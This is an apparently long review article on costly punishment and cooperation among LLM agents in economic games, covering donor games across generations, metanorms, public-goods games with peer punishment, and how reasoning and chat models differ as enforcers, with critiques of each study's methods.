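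The judge also has nobody else to leave the cost to. Suppose that punishing costs 6 points and that each witness would be willing to pay up to 12 to see the offender punished. A witness on its own always punishes, but if there are several, each would rather that another paid. Suppose they all punish with the same probability, and none can do better by changing it. The chance that all the other witnesses hold back must then be 6/12, or one half. With two witnesses, each punishes half the time and the offender escapes in a quarter of cases. With five, each punishes only 16 percent of the time and the offender escapes in 42 percent. More generally, if the price is c, the value of seeing the offender punished is v and there are n witnesses, the chance that nobody punishes is

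(c/v)^(n/(n − 1))

Excessive punishment is just as plausible with models that punish almost automatically. If three witnesses to the theft in Li and Shirado's task all punished, they would together spend 18 points to remove 90 from an offender that had gained 30. A test with a single judge cannot show which of the two failures will happen. The simplest improvement would be to tell the judge that several others have seen the same offence and can also punish it.

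Finally, the prompts state the offence as a fact, but a judge in a real group may have only another agent's report. Because of the threshold that Liu and colleagues found, a one-point mistake can make an equal split look like an offence that the models punish about as often as the worst one. Each task also has only one possible offender, so the judge cannot pick the wrong target. When the models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) had to choose whom to punish in a repeated public-goods game, most of them directed more punishment at those who had contributed more.

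## Punishment in games played over generations

In the experiments described so far, an agent that punishes too much or too little carries on. Outside the laboratory, users can drop an agent that serves them badly and copy the set-up of one that does better. Habits that help an agent do well then spread, whether or not they are good for the group. This should work against punishers, since each of them does worse than the second-order free riders.

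### How strategies pass from one generation to the next

Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Vallinder and Hughes published in December 2024. At the start of a generation, each of 12 agents reads the rules of the donor game, thinks step by step and writes a one-sentence strategy. The agents play 12 rounds, and the program repeats an agent's strategy to it whenever it has to donate. The six agents with the most units survive. Six newcomers then read the survivors' strategies and scores, adapt those strategies to write their own, and join the survivors for the next game. A run lasts ten generations, and all its agents use the same model. Vallinder and Hughes made five runs each with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o.

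Agents alternate between giving and receiving, which favors those that receive in the last round. To correct this, the program runs each generation's game twice, so that every agent receives last in one of them, and ranks agents by their average score. Vallinder and Hughes also meant for no two agents to meet twice, but with 12 rounds and only 11 possible partners, at least one pairing must repeat.

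Before deciding how much to give agent A, a donor learns what share of its holdings A gave to B in the previous round, what share B gave to C in the round before that, and what share C gave to D before that. Vallinder and Hughes chose three steps of history as the least information that would let agents tell a justified refusal from a selfish one. If A gave B very little, the donor can check whether B had given little to C.

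Donations compound, because a recipient can pass on a share of what it has just received. The rules imply the following results if every donor always gives the same share:

| Share of holdings given each time | Average units per agent after 12 rounds |
|---|---|
| 0 percent | 10 |
| 20 percent | 37 |
| 50 percent | 394 |
| 70 percent | 2,240 |
| 80 percent | 5,413 |
| 100 percent | 30,720 |

Vallinder and Hughes measure cooperation by the final total, which more than doubles when generosity rises from 70 to 80 percent. Modest differences in generosity therefore look large, and one very generous run can dominate an average of five runs.

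Survival, by contrast, depends on rank. A donor that gives 10 units falls 10 units behind the ten uninvolved agents and 30 behind the recipient. Generous agents can spread only if others repay them enough to make up for this relative loss.

### Results without punishment

In the basic game, only Claude's average rose over the ten generations. Vallinder and Hughes show in a shorter version of the paper that Claude's groups reached several thousand units per agent, while Gemini's stayed below 600 and GPT-4o's below 40. Several Gemini runs improved for a while and then fell sharply, and all five GPT-4o runs declined. The pattern was the same when the multiplier was 1.5 or 3 instead of 2.

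Claude agents built up cooperation in only three of five runs. In those three, first-generation donations averaged 50, 53 and 54 percent, compared with 44 and 47 percent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that a group ends in mutual defection if its initial generosity is below some threshold. That is plausible, but even if initial generosity had no effect, the two failed runs would be the two with the lowest initial donations one time in ten.

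### Whether punishment helped Claude

In a second version of the game, a donor could spend x units to remove 2x from the recipient. The prompt added a warning that "others may punish you too".

| | Average resources when agents could punish | Percentage of encounters with punishment | Implied number out of 7,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Substantially higher | 0.06 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | Slightly higher, still very low | 1.65 | 119 |
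| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Substantially lower | 14.29 | 1,029 |

The last column follows from the design. Twelve agents form six pairs in each of 12 rounds, so a game has 72 encounters. Two games per generation, ten generations and five runs make 7,200 encounters per model. Vallinder and Hughes do not state which encounters their percentages cover, but all three figures match whole numbers out of 7,200 and do not match whole numbers out of the 1,440 in a single run.

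Gemini's result is the easiest to explain. Its agents punished in one encounter out of seven. A donated unit adds one to the group's total, whereas a unit spent on punishment destroys three, and the group also loses what those three would have grown into. Vallinder and Hughes report how often agents punished but not whom, so some of this may have been antisocial punishment. Agents have a small reason to punish this way because they compete for survival, and punishing improves their position relative to the target whatever the target has done.

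GPT-4o's restraint is more surprising, because it punished in 98 percent of runs when Li and Shirado made it a bystander to a theft. In the donor game, though, it was instructed to maximize its own units, and it could refuse to donate to a stingy recipient without spending any. A model's willingness to punish in a one-off test is evidently a poor guide to what it will do when it has a goal and a response that uses fewer resources.

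Vallinder and Hughes conclude that Claude can use costly punishment to achieve higher scores. But Claude punished only four times in five runs, so at least one run had no punishment.

Punishment can deter free riding even when it is rarely used. People in the experiment Gürerk reported also punished very little by the end, but they had punished heavily at the beginning, and newcomers could see what happened to free riders. Claude's agents had almost no such experience to learn from or pass on. If the option to punish deterred them, it must have done so mainly through the prompt.

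Variation between runs could explain the gain just as well. More Claude runs improved substantially with punishment than without it, but results varied widely. Even if all five runs with punishment had succeeded and only three of the five without it had, there would be a 2 in 9 chance of both failures falling in the group without punishment if punishment made no difference. The averages add little, because compounding lets one or two good runs pull them up.

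The experiment doesn't settle whether punishment helped Claude. Running each version 20 more times could help answer that and would have cost about $400, at $10.21 per run with Claude. Starting both versions from the same first-generation strategies would remove the largest source of luck. A third version, with the warning in the prompt but no power to punish, would show whether the wording alone makes agents more generous.

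### What the longer trace does

Vallinder and Hughes also shortened the trace to a single step, so that donors saw only what the recipient had last given. Cooperation then grew less among Claude agents, and the occasional growth among Gemini agents disappeared. They suggest that agents may use the extra steps to judge whether a refusal was justified, or might simply learn from them how generous the population is.

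One of the published strategies favors the second explanation. To decide how much to give A, a Claude agent in the tenth generation takes a weighted average of the three donations it sees, with 76 percent of the weight on A's, 19 on B's and 5 on C's, and then adds 19 percentage points. Suppose A gave 30 percent to B, and C gave 50. The agent gives A about 60 percent if B had given 80, but only about 46 if B had given 10. A therefore receives less after being mean to a mean agent than after being mean to a generous one, which makes this strategy harder on justified refusals than even Image Scoring.

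That is a single strategy, but Hughes described a similar result in *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, The Cognitive Revolution's podcast interview with both researchers. In preliminary tests, Claude did not seem to distinguish just punishment from unjust. Designers who want agents to excuse justified refusals should probably write that norm into the rules rather than expect it to evolve from a longer record.

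### Whether cooperation makes sense in a game that ends

Zhu and colleagues, who built the public-gossip system ALIGN, object that Vallinder and Hughes tested a finite game, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium. The proof by Zhu's group assumes that everyone knows the number of rounds.

Vallinder and Hughes's prompt gives the current round and mentions a final one, so agents know that the game will end but not when. With a multiplier of 2, donating is then in an agent's interest only if it expects at least an even chance of another round and partners that reward generosity. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects a mistake about game length in its own first version, which scored cooperation in a 15-round game against the prediction for players who know the length, although its players did not.

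The published Claude strategy also goes against what a selfish player would do if it knew when the game would end, which is to donate less in the final rounds. It includes a rule to raise donations in the last 14 percent of rounds, though the agent could never apply it.

Zhu and colleagues are right, however, that the experiment doesn't test groups whose members have to rely on one another's reports, because a central program gives every donor an accurate record.

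### Selection or rewriting

A rise in generosity over ten generations could come from the survival of the most cooperative agents or from how Claude writes the newcomers' strategies. If Claude tends to make any strategy a little more generous when rewriting it, donations will rise even if survival is unrelated to generosity.

Vallinder and Hughes found signs of both in the best run of each model. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. In six generations of the Claude run and two of the GPT-4o run, survivors were also increasingly more generous than the agents that dropped out. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the two effects.

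*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing control, but in a different setting. Twenty agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved arithmetic problems and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, the program replaced it with one whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a successful agent's. In a market that fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent over 25 rounds. In the control, the program removed agents at random and copied the prompts of random parents, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 percent. This rise was not statistically significant over ten runs, but if it is real, rewriting prompts without selecting successful agents could account for about half of the improvement.

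The equivalent control for the donor game would keep six randomly chosen agents in each generation. If Claude's donations still rose, an operator could expect generosity to grow whenever Claude revises its own strategies, but would have no reason to think that the group could resist free riders from outside.

Pilgrim and colleagues also treat each run as one observation, because agents in a run inherit from one another. By that standard, Vallinder and Hughes have five observations per model for each version of the game, however many encounters each run contains.

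### Newer models and mixed groups

Groups in which every agent runs on the same model are convenient but unrealistic. Vallinder told The Cognitive Revolution about a variation that started with four agents of each model and added two newcomers of each in every generation. The mixed group scored only slightly higher than GPT-4o alone, and its scores declined a little over time. Vallinder's explanation is that GPT-4o agents benefited from the others' generosity at first, and the others then became less generous. Selection could never remove the GPT-4o agents because the program kept adding more, however badly they did. Vallinder expected one or two GPT-4o agents to do badly in an established Claude group, but had not tested this.

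Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, studied mixed populations on a much larger scale, using Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini. Each of 512 simulated users had an agent that ran on one of these models and was given either a selfish or a collective instruction. The models wrote their strategies as code beforehand, and over 2,000 generations users tended to copy others who earned more. The table shows the outcome in two games, with welfare scaled so that 0 is the worst possible total and 100 the best.

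| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public-goods game: users with a collective instruction | 40 percent | 11 percent |
| Public-goods game: welfare | 65 | 4 |
| Commons game: users with a collective instruction | 56 percent | 19 percent |
| Commons game: welfare | 91 | 15 |

Small groups probably did better because some happened to contain only collective agents, which earned enough for others to copy them. This hardly ever happens in a group of 64. Agents saw only how many others had cooperated, so they could not avoid or punish a particular free rider. The results therefore show the effects of selection without enforcement, and Willis and colleagues conclude that large groups need reputations, communication or limits on what agents can do.

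Newer models may also rank differently from the three that Vallinder and Hughes tested. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, had each model write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma, then let the three types compete in populations of 12 until one took over. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the cooperative type won 45 to 70 percent of runs, depending on the prompt, compared with 39 to 49 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. This puts an OpenAI model first, whereas GPT-4o came last in Vallinder and Hughes's test. The comparison is loose because players in this game meet the same opponent for 1,000 rounds and can retaliate directly. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, repeated the test with four Chinese models and found that aggressive strategies took over in 1 percent of runs with Qwen3-Max and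 9 percent with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

None of these newer experiments let agents spend resources to punish others, so the evidence that punishment helps Claude over generations still comes from five runs with a model from 2024.

### When agents punish the punishers

Under a metanorm, agents that ignore an offence risk punishment too, so ignoring it may no longer leave them better off than punishing it. The idea comes from a norms game that Robert Axelrod published in 1986, which Horiguchi, Yoshida and Ikegami (2024) adapted for seven GPT-4 agents in *Evolution of Social Norms in LLM Agents using Natural Language*.

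Each agent either takes a test honestly for about 50 points or cheats for about 30 more. The program announces who cheated, and the agents discuss the results one at a time. A speaker can give up 20 points to remove 90 from another agent. Cheating therefore loses points on average once the chance of a single punishment exceeds one in three. The prompt gives each agent scores out of 7 for boldness and vengefulness.

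Agents punished most when both scores were high. In two of the ten discussions under that condition, an honest agent punished a cheater and another cheater retaliated. The agents explained this as a strategy of protecting fellow cheaters. In two more discussions, where nearly everyone had cheated, agents punished those who had punished cheating, on the grounds that they were disrupting order.

Horiguchi and colleagues describe this punishment of agents that punished cheating as a metanorm that arose naturally. It is a metanorm in the broad sense, because it governs enforcement, but it works against the original norm, whereas Axelrod's metanorm punishes agents that let cheating pass. The prompts had also told the agents to be vengeful, which partly explains their readiness to retaliate.

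The cheaters were also partly right, because in the payoffs that Horiguchi and colleagues list, cheating takes nothing from anyone else. If all seven agents cheat, each gains 30 points, and every punishment then destroys 110. An agent that cares about the group's total should object to punishment here. Testing whether agents would protect a harmful practice would require a game in which cheating takes points from the others.

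Horiguchi and colleagues then added selection. In each of 40 generations, the program dropped the two lowest scorers, copied the two highest and changed one trait of one agent at random. Punishment rose at first and then levelled off, and both traits fluctuated around middling values. When short written personalities replaced the numerical trait scores, the outcome varied so much between trials that a single run would have been misleading, as with Claude's donor games. Cheaters soon disappeared in two of the five trials, while a third kept a high rate of cheating.

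Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, assigned the strategies instead of letting them emerge. Eight agents running on Llama 3 70B ate in two groups of four and split each bill equally, so ordering the expensive meal passed most of its extra cost to the others. They started with a mixture of four strategies:

- Reluctant cooperators order the expensive meal until somebody punishes them, and the cheap one from then on.
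- Easy-going cooperators always order the cheap meal and never punish.
- Cooperator-punishers order the cheap meal and punish those who do not.
- Moralists do the same, but also punish agents that fail to punish.

After each meal, an agent compared its score with that of a randomly chosen agent and was more likely to copy that agent's strategy if it had done better. The researchers tried two starting mixtures, each with three levels of punishment, and ran each combination for ten meals.

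When the researchers let the model decide how large the penalties should be, reluctant cooperators took over both mixtures, in one of them by the second meal. The model apparently chose penalties too small to outweigh the gain from ordering the expensive meal. When the researchers set the penalty at 3 or 6 points for each point the punisher spent, moralists and cooperator-punishers displaced the reluctant cooperators in both mixtures. An operator who gives agents the power to punish should therefore work out how much an offender stands to gain, and then specify the size of the penalties.

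The six simulations provide weaker evidence about metanorms. At a penalty of 3, moralists took over one mixture and shared the other with cooperator-punishers. At a penalty of 6, they shared the first and took over the second. This difference is probably due to chance, because the two strategies earn the same once everyone orders the cheap meal and is willing to punish, and under the copying rule an agent adopts the strategy of another with equal earnings half the time. Both mixtures also started with at least two moralists. A simulation without any would show whether cooperator-punishers can hold out against easy-going cooperators.

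## Peer punishment in public-goods games

In the restaurant simulation, the researchers decided which agents would punish and what for. Two studies from 2026 left these decisions to the models, using the standard four-agent public-goods game with 20 points each and a return of 0.4. Neither study found a gain close to what people usually get from the option to punish. Contribution figures alone do not explain why, because punishment can fail if it is excessive, hits the wrong agents, or doesn't change its targets' behavior.

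### How to tell useful punishment from waste

Punishment can raise contributions and still make a group poorer. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*, had 7,100 people play under 360 sets of rules, half of them with punishment. On average, punishment raised contributions from 73 to 80 percent of the endowment. To see whether the groups were better off, the researchers calculated normalized efficiency:

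(E − E₀)/(E₁ − E₀)

E is the group's total earnings after subtracting the fines and the cost of imposing them. E₀ is what the group would earn if nobody gave or punished, and E₁ is what it would earn if everybody gave everything and nobody punished. On average, punishment lowered efficiency from 0.71 to 0.63. In a second wave of games, efficiency fell less, from 0.72 to 0.68.

In the four-agent game, if each point spent on punishment removes 3 from the target, the formula reduces to

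g/20 − s/3

where g is the average contribution and s is the average number of points spent on punishing, both per agent per round. A contributed point adds 0.6 to the group's total, while a point spent on punishment destroys 4. Each point spent therefore has to bring in about 6.7 points of extra contributions to pay for itself. If punishment raises the average contribution from 8 to 12, the group gains only if agents spend less than 0.6 points each per round. The comparison should cover the whole game, because the final round leaves out the early fines.

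A second check is whom the agents punish. In a regression of punishment received on the target's contribution, the slope is the extra punishment an agent receives for each extra point it gives. The slope should be negative. Each extra point given lowers the giver's payoff by 0.6, and each punishment point received lowers it by 3, so the slope has to be steeper than −0.2 for giving more to raise an agent's payoff. A slope near zero means that punishment is unrelated to contributions, and a positive slope means antisocial punishment. The regression should compare agents in the same group and round. Otherwise, a group that both gives and punishes heavily can make punishment look antisocial even if every group punishes only its lowest contributor.

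Revenge is the most likely motive for antisocial punishment among people. Researchers can look for it in agents by comparing the punishment an agent receives in one round with the punishment it gives in the next. The first round serves as a control because no agent has been fined yet.

These checks matter because the remedies differ. A cap on spending limits excessive punishment, but it only makes misdirected punishment cheaper.

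The effect of punishment also depends on the setting. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which punishment raises average earnings when cooperation is valuable enough relative to its cost and fines are large enough relative to the price of imposing them. Human data support the second condition only weakly. Alsobay and colleagues tested settings with fines of one to four times the price, and that ratio hardly helped to predict whether punishment would help. Whether players could talk to one another was more than three times as important to the prediction as any other feature. In one cluster of similar settings, punishment raised efficiency from 0.56 to 0.80, and in another it cut efficiency from 0.78 to 0.44. When 53 academics tried to predict the effect in new settings, their average forecast was hardly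 better than always guessing the mean, so testing a setting with and without punishment is more reliable than a designer's intuition.

Both studies of language models tested punishment among agents that could not talk to one another. People also benefit less from punishment when they cannot talk.

### Heavy punishment in SILICA

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) introduced SILICA, a set of five games for checking whether groups of agents behave like people. The runs began in August 2026 and used 12 open models, all small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. In the public-goods game with punishment, four agents played ten rounds. After seeing the contributions, each agent could spend up to 10 points punishing each of the others, and every point spent took 3 points from the agent punished.

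Agents in the median model bought punishment in 97 percent of runs, but a single fine is enough for a run to count. Median spending, a more informative measure, was 2.5 points per agent per round. If every fine took full effect, spending at that rate would lower normalized efficiency by 0.83. Each agent would then end the round with 22 points even if all four contributed everything, compared with 20 if nobody contributed or punished. Punishment on this scale is wasteful regardless of its effect on contributions, much like Gemini 1.5 Flash's over-punishing in the donor game.

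Punishment did not raise contributions much either, if at all. Final-round contributions fell in four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, in one case by 53 percent of the endowment, or more than 10 points. Across 11 models, higher spending on punishment tended to go with larger falls, with a rank correlation of −0.84.

This strong correlation does not prove that the spending caused the falls. Low contributions may have provoked the fines. Some models' contributions could also fall further than others'. Without punishment, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B were giving almost everything by the last round, while Qwen3-32B was giving nothing, so its contributions could not have fallen.

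Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-8B never punished, and their contributions did not change. This is weak evidence that restraint protected cooperation, because both models repeated the same contribution even in the game without punishment. In the first and last rounds of every run of that game, Qwen3-14B gave exactly half its endowment and Qwen3-8B gave all of it. The correlation appears to include both models despite this problem.

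An experiment within a single model could test whether heavier punishment causes contributions to fall further. Some groups could have a cap of 2 punishment points per target and others a cap of 10, with nothing else changed. If contributions fell further under the higher cap, heavier punishment would be the likely reason.

Bin Tareaf concludes that these agents respond to punishment in the opposite way to people. Whether that is right depends on whom the agents fined, which neither the spending nor the correlation shows. If they fined generous agents, giving less was a reasonable response, and people in some cities seem to respond the same way.

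### Who gets punished

The appendix to *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (June 2026) does show this. Its author, Po Han Teo, used six sizes of one open model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The game and prices were the same as in SILICA. The slopes in the table use the regression described above, and the last column is the correlation between punishment received in one round and punishment given in the next.

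| Parameters | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, with punishment | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 9.78 | 9.53 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 billion | 12.99 | 10.79 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 billion | 11.45 | 9.12 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 billion | 15.56 | 13.59 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 billion | 12.47 | 10.29 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
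| 32 billion | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

Contributions were lower with punishment at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. In the human experiments that Teo uses for comparison, punishment raised final contributions by about 12 tokens, from 3.0 to 15.2.

None of the models could have matched that gain, because the least generous already gave 8 of its 20 tokens. Without punishment, the models' contributions mostly stayed flat or rose, as they did in SILICA, whereas people's decline, so punishment had less room to raise them. Contributions could still have risen at every size, but punishment did not increase them at any size.

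Models imitating people don't seem to show the same decay. In *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a model simulate the players in 250 games from the experiment by Alsobay and colleagues, some with punishment. The simulation scored −1.0 for predicting group earnings, on a scale where 0 is an uninformed guess and 100 is as close as a second human sample would come. The score was 65.5 when each simulated player had a note describing how sharply a real participant cut contributions after others behaved badly.

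A more basic problem with Teo's comparison is that the prompts asking agents for a contribution never mention fines. The appendix prints every prompt the agents received, and these show only the contributions and the agent's own earnings from earlier rounds. An agent deciding how much to give therefore couldn't know that others might fine it for giving too little, except perhaps from an unexplained drop in earnings. Since a threat cannot deter agents that don't know about it, the absence of a cooperative gain is weak evidence about how these models respond to punishment.

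The targeting results do not have this problem, since the agents saw everyone's contributions when deciding whom to fine. At 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents punished high contributors more than low ones. At 32 billion, they punished low contributors more. If the study measures punishment in points, the slope of −0.25 is just steep enough to make giving more worthwhile. Agents at the two remaining sizes punished almost regardless of contributions.

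Teo describes the antisocial punishment as a reflex that is already present in round 1. This is true of the 1.5- and 14-billion-parameter models, but the 7-billion-parameter model first punished low contributors and later reversed. The slopes also changed substantially with the wording, and Teo treats them as a secondary result that needs repeating. Their order across the six model sizes is irregular, and only the largest model clearly targets free riders, so they do not show that larger models punish more sensibly.

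The correlations in the last column are all close to zero, which Teo takes as a lack of retaliation. The prompts made such low correlations almost inevitable, because an agent choosing whom to punish saw the current contributions but no record of the fines it had received. A fair test of retaliation would show each agent its fines from the previous round.

The program also recorded a zero whenever it could not find a number in an agent's free-text answer, so the amounts of punishment are minimum figures. If these failures are random, they would also shrink a slope in proportion to the share of replies lost, so losing a third of replies would make it a third too small. That would contradict Teo's argument that the slopes and correlations are little affected because they are relative measures. The misdirected punishment may be worse than the table suggests.

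### How much depends on the prompt

Teo also gave the same sanction four names: "punishment", "deduction", "fee" and "points". None of them consistently raised or lowered contributions. "Punishment" did not discourage giving compared with the milder "deduction". At 32 billion parameters, for example, contributions ended at 7.98 tokens with "punishment" and 7.50 with "deduction".

The names made a difference, though without a clear pattern. At 14 billion parameters, final contributions ranged from 5.92 tokens with "points" to 10.70 with "punishment". At 7 billion, they reached 16.03 with "fee", slightly above the 15.56 given without punishment. The table uses the name "deduction", with which the 7-billion model gave less than it did without punishment, so for this model even the direction of the effect depends on the name.

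Bin Tareaf tested this kind of sensitivity more systematically. Swapping the order of the two options in a prisoner's dilemma, without changing the wording or payoffs, cut cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1 8B. In the public-goods game, presenting an agent's persona as a table instead of a sentence raised Qwen 2.5 7B's contributions by 21 percent of the endowment, or about 4 points. That is twice the change Teo found in the same model when adding punishment.

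Such changes of format had a significant effect in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes of content, such as giving the agents a selfish persona or framing the choice in moral terms, had one in 56 of 111. Neither the order test nor the persona test involved punishment. But the rare large effects are big enough to create or hide the result of a punishment experiment, and researchers cannot tell from a prompt in advance whether it will produce one.

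The two studies also got different results for the same models under the same rules. Without punishment, Qwen 2.5 7B finished with contributions of about 9.6 points in SILICA and 15.6 in Teo's experiment, while Qwen 2.5 14B finished with 15.8 and 12.5. The smaller model thus contributed less than the larger one in SILICA but more in Teo's experiment. Anyone testing punishment should therefore repeat the comparison with several versions of the prompt, including different orders of the group's members, and rely on a result only if its direction stays the same across them.

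### Whether the points matter to the models

Stavros Anagnou and Christoph Salge raise a broader objection to such experiments in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (November 2026). The experimenter usually supplies both the payoffs and the goal, which largely determine the outcome. Models' training data also includes writing about these games, so a prompt that opens by naming a public-goods game gives them an easy cue. For example, the prompt printed in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) names the game and tells each of four agents that its "sole objective" is to maximize its own score.

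Recognition of the experiments is not a convincing explanation for these results. Teo's neutral prompt calls the game a "4-person decision task" and sets no goal. Bin Tareaf asked the models separately whether they could identify each experiment, and their answers did not predict their behavior. If the models had been reproducing the published findings, contributions would have decayed without punishment and risen with it, but mostly they did neither. Recognition could matter more with newer models, which can usually tell what such simulations are for.

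The objection about payoffs is harder to answer. Anagnou and Salge say that an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behavior when that thing is threatened, whether or not it really wants anything. By this standard, a fine works only if the agent acts as though losing points matters, and a model that hasn't been told to earn points may have no reason to act that way. Punishment might then fail in an experiment that gives agents no goal and succeed among agents whose users have told them to make money, or the reverse.

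Four of the models in SILICA changed their behavior when punishment became possible. They may have been responding to the threatened loss of points, or only to a longer prompt that mentioned the option to punish. Varying only the size of the fine, with the rest of the prompt unchanged, would help separate these explanations. Researchers should also measure what agents contribute afterwards, because Anagnou and Salge warn that a model may apologize and promise to do better without changing what it does.

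They also propose removing the means of enforcement to see whether the behavior stops. If it persists and enforcement never created it, it is not a norm that the group maintains. In SILICA, most models keep their contributions steady or raise them in the public-goods game without punishment, so fines do not explain why they keep giving. Another test is to run many groups from similar starting points, because groups with real norms can settle on different ones. Qwen3-14B gave half in every run, which looks much more like a fixed habit of the model than a norm its groups arrived at.

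The objection limits which results an operator can apply to a deployed agent. An agent that buys supplies for a firm may have instructions to get a good deal and a trained tendency to help whoever it deals with, but no score for either. It could ignore a fine that would deter an agent in a game, or take a mild complaint very seriously. The operator can only find out by testing the agent with the instructions it will have in use.

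### Small models and strong ones

Both studies use only small open models, with at most 32 billion parameters, that are far weaker than the strongest available in 2026. Their behavior may be a reasonable guide to what a cheap agent running on someone's own computer would do, but it is little evidence of what the leading commercial models would do.

Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, published in April 2026, and found that cooperation ranged from 1.5 percent with GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation fell across successive generations of OpenAI's small models but rose across Google's.

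In ten-round games without peer punishment, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, when its partner could no longer respond. By contrast, Teo's largest model almost always gave its usual amount even when the prompt announced the final round. A model whose choices depend this much on consequences, as Gemini's did, might well respond to fines that the small models ignored. It might also leave free riders unpunished in the last round, when punishing them would gain it nothing.

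## How reasoning models and chat models differ as enforcers

A reasoning model is more likely than a chat model to work out what a fine costs the punisher and who benefits, which could make it a better enforcer or a more reluctant one. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran the best-known test between January and March 2025 and concluded that reasoning models tend to free ride where chat models cooperate. Zhu's group, which built the gossip system ALIGN, disputes this interpretation.

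### A choice between two groups

The game follows Gürerk's experiment, in which people chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Seven agents running on the same model play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joins one of the two groups and gives 0 to 20 tokens to that group's pool. The program multiplies each pool by 1.6 and shares it equally among the group's members.

Each agent has another 20 tokens. In the sanctioning group, members see one another's contributions and can spend these tokens on rewards or punishment. Each token spent on a reward adds 1 to the recipient's payoff, and each token spent on punishment removes 3. If everyone contributes everything and nobody punishes, each agent ends the round with 52 tokens. If nobody contributes or punishes, each ends with 40.

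| | Tokens given, of 20 | Payoff per round | Chose sanctions (%) | Free riding (%) | Punishments per reward | Implied punishment tokens per agent per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | – | 92.9 | – | 1.66 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B (chat) | 18.71 | 46.83 | 99.6 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o mini (chat) | 14.88 | 41.40 | 58.9 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (chat) | 14.34 | 45.71 | 98.5 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.7 |
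| GPT-4o (chat) | 13.71 | 48.07 | 97.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning) | 12.57 | 36.95 | 70.5 | 29.5 | 0.88 | 2.6 |
| o3-mini, medium effort (reasoning) | 11.07 | 41.47 | 100 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| o3-mini, low effort (reasoning) | 9.28 | 43.71 | 42.9 | 7.2 | 0.22 | 0.5 |
| o1-preview (reasoning) | 9.24 | 43.49 | 47.6 | 51.4 | 0.08 | 0.5 |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 5.39 | 39.83 | 28.0 | 69.3 | 0.60 | 0.9 |

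Free riding here means contributing 5 tokens or fewer. The last column follows from the payoff rules. Each contributed token adds 0.6 to the total in either group, so if agents contribute c tokens on average, they would earn an average of 40 + 0.6c before sanctions. Rewards only move tokens between agents, whereas each token spent on punishment lowers the total by 4. The amount of punishment is the gap between 40 + 0.6c and the actual average payoff, divided by 4.

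The chat models gave between 69 and 94 percent of their endowment, and the reasoning models between 27 and 63 percent. The human figures are not directly comparable with the models', even where they look similar, as with Llama. The human average of 18.3 covers only the sanctioning group, and the 92.9 percent is the share of people who had joined that group by the last round, whereas the models' figures cover every choice in both groups. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from a single run each, and the others from five.

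### Where the free riding happened

The percentages suggest that the reasoning models free rode mainly by staying out of the sanctioning group. Each run contains 105 decisions. In the o1-preview run, agents chose the group without sanctions 55 times and free rode 54 times. With o3-mini at high effort, agents did each 31 times. Over o1-mini's five runs, agents chose the group without sanctions 378 times and free rode 364 times.

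These are probably almost all the same decisions. If so, agents from these three models gave roughly 18 or 19 tokens on average when they joined the sanctioning group, about as much as people did. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) similarly summarises the finding as reasoning models often avoiding the sanctioning institution. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, never free rode, even though it chose the group without sanctions 41 percent of the time.

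An operator who makes enforcement optional should therefore expect some reasoning agents to opt out, even if they would behave well if it were mandatory.

### How o3-mini ended up below 40 tokens

At high effort, o3-mini contributed more than any other reasoning model and earned the least of all. Its average payoff of 36.95 tokens is lower than the 40 that agents would get if nobody contributed. An average contribution of 12.57 yields 47.54 tokens before sanctions. Punishment accounts for the 10.59-token difference between that amount and the final payoff, because nothing else in the game destroys tokens.

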